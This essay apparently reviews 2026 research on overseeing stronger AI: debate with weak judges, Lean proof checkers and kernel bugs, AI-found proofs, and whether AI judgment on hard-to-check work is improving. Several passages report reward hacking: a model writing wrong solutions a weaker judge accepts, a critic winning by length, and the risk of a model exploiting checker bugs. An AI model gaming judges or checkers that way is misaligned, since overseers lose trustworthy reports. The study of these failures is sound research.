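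*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and suggests that how well debate works also depends on the kind of task. Debate can work well when the debaters quote from a text that the judge can't see. Its advantage over hearing a single adviser was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Superhuman work often resembles these harder cases, because the judge may have all the material and still not understand it.

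Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, who judged unfamiliar claims about science and technology. In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing one adviser, who argued for a true or a false statement, did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

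Debate clearly helped these people, but they still got 42% of two-option questions wrong. Combining several people's votes, giving some more weight than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges produced no significant improvement.

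Weak judges may do better with a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models resolve their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. Stronger judges seem to learn from the conflict itself, while the weakest seem to find an agreed chain of steps easier to follow.

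Debate can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning when there is no answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker Gemini model judged its solutions. Without debate, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong.

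| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the answer key. More importantly, both the judge and the model stayed accurate for much longer. Without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if training continues. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

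The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit also keeps the critic from explaining complicated errors. A critic that wins almost every debate is easy to notice, but on work with no known answers, one that used a subtler trick to win a few extra debates would look much like one that had found real mistakes.

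## When can a mechanical check replace trust in the model?

A proof checker only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so its result doesn't depend on the argument's length or polish, which can mislead a model that judges another model's work. Where such a check exists, readers can trust a proof that passes, regardless of who or what wrote it and how often that author makes mistakes.

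### How a proof checker works

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and software breaks the proof down into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. The rest of the software doesn't have to be correct, because the kernel checks its output.

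Suppose somebody wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, and defines an even number as twice a whole number.

1. Take two even numbers, m and n. By the definition, m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b.
2. Therefore m + n = 2a + 2b.
3. By the distributive law, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).
4. Since a + b is a whole number, m + n is even by the definition.

The kernel checks that the first and last steps apply the definition correctly and that the third matches a proved law. If the third step had 2(a × b) on the right, the kernel would reject the proof. But it doesn't check whether the definition matches what people mean by "even". If the author had defined an even number as four times a whole number, the same proof with 4 in place of 2 would pass, but it would prove a theorem about multiples of four.

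A model that finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts can still supply proofs that people can rely on, because the proof checker's kernel rejects the other 999. The model's unreliability only adds computing time.

Until recently, mathematics fitted the sceptics' claim that checking takes as much effort as the work itself. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's system wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Running the check can still require a powerful computer. A mathematician whom Anthropic asked to examine that proof reports in a blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), that his own computer ran out of memory and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

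### Can the checker be wrong?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. No one has yet proved or disproved it. Kumar's proof exploited a bug in the kernel, as Lean's creator explains in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

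A second, independent checker helps as long as its bugs differ from the kernel's. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. He compared relying on one to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. That was fair on July 30, but within days a security-focused AI from OpenAI found several more bugs in the kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them, according to de Moura.

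A model under pressure to produce a proof might instead look for a bug that makes the proof checker accept a false theorem, just as models have exploited flawed tests. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being asked. He still created con-leche to guard against the danger. It is a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

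### Three results from late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge posted no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

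The code has 17 million lines. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months, but mathematicians certified the proof a day after its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence:

- **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
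- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The first of these didn't depend on Alpöge or Claude. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The checks were quick. In Sutherland's (2026) log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

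The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about long random strings of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs, except on a small fraction of strings. The start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof in November. Its paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that the proof checker Lean accepted it.

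People have also read this proof. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August worked through it and wrote a shorter explanation. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he endorsed it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he says he believes it because of the Lean certificate and the experts who have understood it.

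Neither prevented people from misreading the result. A proof checker can't catch an error in what somebody says about a theorem. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the proof had ended the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers that far outperform ordinary ones. But the theorem doesn't affect the best-known quantum speed-ups, such as Shor's method for factoring large numbers, because those use inputs with a hidden pattern.

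In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under stretching and bending also matches it smoothly, without creases. A single exception would refute it, and according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exists. In its six papers, OpenAI says that there are infinitely many.

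The papers also contain a second proof of the main result, based on methods that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) notes that this proof has no Lean version yet and jokes, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Readers still have to trust the second proof, but if it turned out to be wrong, the conjecture would still be false, because the first proof has a Lean version.

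### Past the limits of human data

The models produced correct work even though no human had written a proof of any of these results. In another case, the answer also contradicted what many experts believed. The effort needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n to the power ω, and computer scientists have tried to find ω since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. In November, OpenAI published a proof that it is 9/4. A model that only reproduced expert opinion would probably have answered 2.

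The models still relied heavily on human work, though in these cases they went beyond it. Physical Superintelligence says its proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians, and Alpöge's code uses the definitions and theorems in Mathlib, to which more than 700 people have contributed.

These successes don't show how often the models are wrong, because failed attempts seldom get published. Unchecked mathematics from strong systems does contain mistakes. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and three have since been retracted because of a sign error. According to Xena, none of the three came with Lean code.

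### A correct proof of the wrong statement

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would reveal the problem. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Suppose the author requires a, b and c to be positive but also mistakenly requires c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ alone is bigger than cⁿ, so the misstated theorem has a one-line proof. Lean would rightly accept it, and a careless reader might think the line proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

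A gap between a paper and its code can have the same effect. In one paper, OpenAI claims an unrestricted proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. In about 38 of the 290 cases (13%) where OpenAI supplied Lean code for a theorem, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader could wrongly assume that any paper with Lean code has had its main result proved in Lean.

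How much people have to read varies widely. The Riemann hypothesis takes a line or two to state in Mathlib, using definitions that experts have already checked. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is much harder to state. The company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully.

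He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem says its list is complete, so a definition that accidentally left out one of the groups would normally make the theorem false. A proof is weaker evidence for theorems that a mistake could make easier to prove, like the one with c smaller than a.

### From proofs to programs

Software developers mostly rely on tests, which check only a sample of a program's behaviour. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. Formal verification instead proves that the program meets its specification for every input, just as the proof about even numbers covers every pair.

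The specification can leave out something important. If a sorting program only has to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The developer must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Even then, a program too slow to be useful would pass unless the specification covered speed.

A specification for sorting needs only a few conditions, but one for a payroll program would need the tax rules of every place where the company has staff, kept up to date. Some requirements, such as a screen that customers find clear, can't be stated precisely. Writing specifications can therefore be the expensive part of the work, even if a model writes the program and the proof for almost nothing.

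Breitner's checker, con-leche, is a good example of verified software written by AI. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his heavy supervision. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when it checks Mathlib, so verification didn't make it slow. Lean announced con-leche eleven weeks after Breitner first gave Claude instructions on a forerunner, which he abandoned. That is quick for software of this kind, but it still took weeks of an expert's attention.

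The guarantee has two gaps. First, it covers con-leche's code but not the compiler that turns the code into a running program. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug in one compiler is unlikely to exist in the other.

Second, the specification covers only false acceptance, so a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it. In a mild example from Sutherland's log, the versions of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with Lean at the time did not process the Riemann proof because they didn't support one construction in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. Such an omission is inconvenient, but it doesn't lead anyone to trust a wrong result.

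Models don't yet produce such proofs on demand. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 24 tasks in three practical systems: Lean, Dafny (a language for writing verified programs) and DRAT (a format for proving that a set of logical conditions has no solution). GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 16 tasks, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra completed about 12. Both models have stronger successors. The researchers kept only tasks that Sol could solve when it had a reference solution and that at least one weaker model failed.

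A failure rate of one in three would be alarming for unchecked work, but here the user knows which eight tasks have no accepted proof and can try again, use a better model or hire a person.

### Cheap checks without a formal proof

Some answers are easy to recognise as correct without a formal specification. In October 2026, the news agency AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers. An engineer, Carter Church, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The evidence for such a solution is that the decoded letter makes sense.

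A decryption that makes sense is strong evidence that the key is right, if the message is long enough. A simple cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. But so few strings of letters form meaningful sentences that, according to the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 theory, about 28 letters of English are usually enough to leave only one key that gives a sensible message. With several hundred letters, a key that gives a sensible message is almost certainly right, except perhaps for a few letters that rarely appear.

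Language models write sensible text so well that a fluent translation doesn't prove they have deciphered a message correctly. The model must also supply the key, so that somebody can apply it mechanically to the original and check that it gives the same words. Even then, parts of the message can remain uncertain, because some old ciphers use a separate number for each name. If a number appears only once, many names would fit the sentence, and the model could invent one just as it invents a stranger's birthday.

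Interactive proofs let a verifier check, with little computation, claims that it couldn't settle alone. The verifier asks a much more powerful prover random questions that the prover can answer reliably only if its claim is true. Shu and colleagues illustrate this with two graphs (networks of dots joined by lines). The prover claims that no relabelling of the dots would turn one graph into the other. For large graphs, the verifier may have no practical way to test this directly.

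1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
2. It shuffles the labels on the dots and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this many times.

If the graphs are different, a sufficiently powerful prover always gives the right answer. If they are the same, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time. A false claim that the graphs differ survives 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The verifier doesn't have to understand how the prover recognises the graphs or assume that the prover is honest, but the verifier must keep its own choices secret.

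The computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that protocols of this kind exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes an impractically long time. Unlike a debate with a human or AI judge, the protocol has a known error rate that doesn't depend on how persuasive the prover is. But it only works for claims with a precise mathematical form, so it can't check a claim like "this merger will succeed".

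Models often fail to carry out such a protocol. Shu and colleagues included 40 tasks with several rounds of questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 21 of them. In the 40 runs they analysed in detail, it failed eight tasks despite finding the right method, for example because it broke the protocol's rules.

### A limit on systems that never make mistakes

A system that either solves a problem correctly or abstains would need no outside check. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing, prove that such a system must have gaps. They define three properties:

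- An **accurate** system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- People **trust** a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A **human-level** system has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three. The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of logic and computation. Suppose a system, A, judges whether computer programs always finish. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, whose input is a program, P, and a record of A's reasoning about P. If the record is genuine and shows A concluding that P always finishes, G runs P on that same input and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

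If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it only runs programs that A has correctly judged to finish. Suppose A also judged that G always finishes. If G were then run on its own code and the record of that judgment, its output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. An accurate A must therefore abstain on G. But anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G always finishes, so they can solve a problem that A can't.

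The theorem rules out a trusted, error-free system that covers everything people can prove, but it allows systems that far exceed people on almost every other problem. The gap is also harmless for unchecked use, because the system abstains on G instead of giving a wrong answer. A second system that assumes A is accurate could solve the problem with the same argument a person uses.

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible and still useful. A model that makes one mistake in a billion answers isn't accurate by their definition, so their main theorem doesn't apply to it. However, they prove a similar limit for systems that give calibrated probabilities.

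The people's advantage over A also depends on their trust being justified. If A has wrongly judged even one program to finish, G may run forever on that program, and everyone who trusted A will be wrong about G. Similarly, the proof behind con-leche's guarantee assumes that set theory contains no contradiction. Gödel showed that set theory can't prove this about itself unless it does contain one.

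## Does progress on checkable work carry over to work that is hard to check?

Much important work has nothing like a proof checker. Suppose a laboratory director can fund only one of two research directions, and the one she picks produces a modest result after three years. Nobody will know what the other would have produced, and her colleagues may disagree about whether the result was worth three years. Corporate strategy, public policy and much design work are hard to check for similar reasons.

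Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a quick score for each attempt, which work that is hard to check doesn't provide. Outcomes that arrive late also depend a lot on luck. If a good strategist's plans succeed 50% of the time and a mediocre one's succeed 40% of the time, it takes nearly 400 completed plans from each to tell them apart reliably. A developer who trained a model on such outcomes would face the same noise and wait years for each result.

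Models might still get better at this work through what they learn elsewhere, or through some substitute for the missing score.

### Ways for skill to spread

The simplest possibility is that reasoning skills carry over from one kind of work to another. Practice on mathematics may teach a model to test its assumptions and drop an approach that isn't working, and those habits would also help it plan a company's merger. But the practice wouldn't teach the model what the company's owners care about most.

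Developers can also train a judge. They collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward. Such a judge can be wrong often and still be useful. Suppose it picks the better of two random proposals with probability a. If its scores and the proposals' true quality both follow bell curves, the correlation between them is

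r = sin(π(a − ½))

The proposal this judge rates highest out of 100 is on average about 2.5 × r standard deviations better than a typical one.

| Judge picks the better of two | Correlation with true quality | Average quality of its favourite from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | typical |
| 60% | 0.31 | better than 78% of proposals |
| 77% | 0.75 | better than 97% |
| 90% | 0.95 | better than 99% |

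The table assumes that nobody wrote the proposals to please the judge. Reinforcement learning breaks that assumption because it trains the model to produce whatever the judge overrates. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model's accuracy fell while a weaker judge kept giving it higher rewards. Something similar may be happening in products. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also says it is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. These are a reviewer's impressions, based partly on users' reactions, not measurements.

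A rubric gives the judge a list of criteria. A transport plan might earn points for estimating its costs, comparing alternatives and identifying who would lose out. The criteria make the judge's scores more consistent, but a plan could meet all of them and still rest on a badly wrong forecast of how many people will take the bus.

Simulation replaces the slow outcome with a fast one. A model could try a tax policy in a simulated economy thousands of times in a day, though it would also learn to exploit the simulation's errors. A developer can also use history by giving a model only what people knew in 2025, asking it what to do next, and comparing its answer with what happened in 2026. But history records only the choices people made, so it doesn't show how the laboratory director's second option would have turned out.

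Finally, a long project may break down into parts that somebody can check. Cotra suggests that many software projects lasting months are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. AI managers might then divide up the work and AI workers complete the pieces. She expects this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months, and that work is hard to check.

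*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic and argues that AI judges, human preferences and simulated research will not be enough. It also says that most people probably judge models' progress on hard-to-check work from daily use, where a model's research idea often needs major changes to be usable.

### Where the gap shows up

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

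The models did improve at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated them "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Press accounts interpret this differently. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same rating, but its summary says no model cleared the bar. Both verdicts could be right if the bar was for competent work, since competent work isn't always useful.

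The update has too few judgment tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them, and Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain hard to establish. But the trend on the checkable tasks is clear, and Faisal reports that the best models can now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar contrast. Agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were significantly weaker on those that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

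OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks, which fell far short of METR's trend, support the same conclusion. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

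Hard-to-check tasks also tend to come with vaguer instructions than benchmark tasks and depend more on knowledge that nobody has written down, so these gaps may have causes other than the lack of automatic checks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's records of agents at work for properties that would explain why agents are so much stronger on some tasks than on others. It found little or no support for any of its hypotheses. The author mostly attributes this to limits in the data and method, so the cause remains open.

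Models' skill at writing code that works seems to have carried over to code quality, which is harder to check. Tests can check whether a program works, but whether it is tidy and easy to maintain is partly a matter of opinion. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects couldn't easily use as it was, because of poor formatting, missing tests or low general quality. On FrontierCode 2.0, the best model of late 2026 produces changes that a maintainer would accept about half the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, and developers may have trained models on code quality itself, using judges and rubrics. Either way, code quality improved without a complete automatic check.

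### Can models tell a good research proposal from a bad one?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this for AI safety research, where progress often has no agreed measure. They built the test in stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal.
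3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

This left 92 pairs, and each model had to predict which proposal in each pair the confident researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other 18 models' results were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

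Experts had trouble with the task too. Before discussion and filtering, one researcher's preferences predicted another's only 53% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. The researchers scored 15 proposals in 90 minutes, or six minutes per proposal, before discussing them. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

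The test is also small. Guessing at random on its 92 pairs would give a score below 40% or above 60% about one time in twenty. A single random guesser has about a 4% chance of doing as well as Fable 5 did, but the best of 19 would do so about half the time. The pairs also reuse the same 50 proposals, so they contain less information than 92 independent pairs would. Narrowing the margin of error from ten percentage points to three would take about 1,100 independent pairs.

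The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported, because the researchers' 77% lies well outside the model's margin of error. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two proposals changed models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, even though the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right.

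Such faults may be fixable. Fable 5 scored 12 points lower, at 48%, when it had less time to reason, so the extra reasoning may have helped, though with only 92 pairs the difference could be partly luck.

Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other new models scored near chance. The rerun gives no sign that models' judgment is improving along with their mathematics and programming, but the test would easily miss a moderate improvement. If one model's true accuracy were 50% and another's 60%, the weaker one would score higher about one time in twelve.

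Even a much larger version of TASTE would measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Most experts once expected ω to be 2, and a model that correctly disagreed would have lost points. A model could in principle score low on TASTE because its judgment is better than the researchers', but the effect of swapping the order makes that unlikely here.

### Good at experiments, weaker at choosing questions

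In the same month, AI agents did very well at a different kind of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

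This is compatible with the TASTE results. People had already decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them. An agent with a score to improve can try a method and drop it if it fails, so it doesn't have to know in advance which idea is best. On TASTE, a model has to choose an idea before anyone has run an experiment. An earlier project, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, also gave agents a measurable problem, which was to use a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one.

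Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need to recognise unsound ideas before spending time and computing power on them, because automation may otherwise produce more flawed research instead of speeding up good research. To test this ability, they built SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 1,099 real research proposals.

Designing experiments falls between the two cases. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so programming skill did not affect the results. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the standard.

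This measure of taste compares how much computing power researchers need to reach the same score, so someone who needs half as much as the expert has twice the taste. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the experts' taste (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

How fast this skill is growing depends on how it is measured. The factor has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores have not sped up and still double about every 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge because scores tend to flatten out as a researcher uses more computing power, so a slightly better score may match what would otherwise take several times as much computing.

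TasteVal fixes the problem in advance and scores the result, so it doesn't test the choice of what to work on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, studied that choice by comparing models' ideas with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were much worse at matching the concrete approaches. The difference probably comes from the scoring. There are few broad directions and many possible methods, so a model can easily propose a good method that nobody happened to publish that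 year. *IdeaTaste* counts such a method as a miss, while Hall and Myers could count it as an improvement.

The weaknesses seem to combine when an agent has to handle a whole open-ended project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the conclusion in its title on a test built from two unpublished papers, whose findings the agents could not have looked up. The papers' authors wrote out their main research questions, and the agents received thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. Two papers are a small sample, but the test required skills that a task with a fixed score does not, such as noticing that a promising approach had failed and going back.

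### Why forecasts depend on this

AI research is itself a mixture of checkable and hard-to-check work. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose 80% of the effort in research goes into checkable work, such as writing code and running experiments, and AI makes that part 20 times as fast. Research as a whole then goes about 4.2 times as fast. Speeding up only the checkable part further can never make research more than 5 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the other 20%, research would go about 7 times as fast.

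One kind of work can partly replace the other, although the formula assumes it can't. A laboratory with enough computing power to try ten directions doesn't need to know beforehand which is best. In Sherburn's measure, computing power can also substitute for taste, since a researcher with half the taste needs twice the computing power. How much can be replaced this way depends on how much computing power is available.

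Todd thinks models' progress on hard-to-check work trails their progress on checkable work by only a couple of years. If that lag stays constant, it would push a forecast back by about two years, but if it is growing, it could push the forecast back by decades.

Faisal reports that, by Ramez Naam's figures, the gap between the forecasts and AI's success on real tasks inside companies has roughly tripled since June. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead forecasters because they favour clearly defined tasks. If the companies' own figures began to rise as fast as benchmark scores, that would count against his view.

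Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, now expects faster progress. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

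Progress in mathematics is good evidence about the checkable part of AI research, where a computer can measure whether a change to a model's training helps. It is weaker evidence about choosing what to study, and weaker still about fields such as policy. Patel's forecast would look doubtful if, by late 2028, models had kept solving famous problems but leading laboratories still relied on people to set their research directions.

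Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers an even shorter timeline. She concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that AI has already doubled the company's pace of progress. If each gain in speed helps produce the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the hard-to-check part of research also speeds up, or at least doesn't hold back the rest. The extrapolation would fail if the speed-up stayed near twofold while models kept improving at well-defined tasks.

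Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in late November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would yield AI better than any human expert. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he had argued that AI progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' ideas, so automating the researchers would not speed up progress proportionally. He also thought that full automation would require several abilities that models still lacked.

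Rapid progress at a laboratory whose computing power had hardly grown would count against the first argument. AI systems that took over whole occupations in the next few years, including the parts that people now supervise, would count against the second. An intelligence explosion before 2029 would surprise Erdil but wouldn't prove him wrong, because he gives it a one-in-five chance.

Other sceptics define general AI partly by its reliability. They say that if people do a task correctly 99.999% of the time, a general AI must do at least as well, and that it must learn new tasks from as few examples as a person needs. Some put the chance of such a system by the early 2030s below 0.1%. They argue that automatically graded tests don't cover most intellectual work and that models fail at things no competent person would get wrong. Since the proofs of late 2026, they can no longer argue, as they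 could in 2025, that models have made no original discoveries.

The remaining arguments don't justify so low a probability. People reach 99.999% only on narrow, well-practised tasks, and by the 3/n rule, confirming that anyone had would take about 300,000 error-free attempts. A fairer test would give a model an unfamiliar job and a new employee's training, then compare its mistakes with those of experienced staff. If models matched experienced staff across many jobs, that would be strong evidence against these sceptics' view, but Hong's tests at Epoch AI suggest that models can't do this yet.
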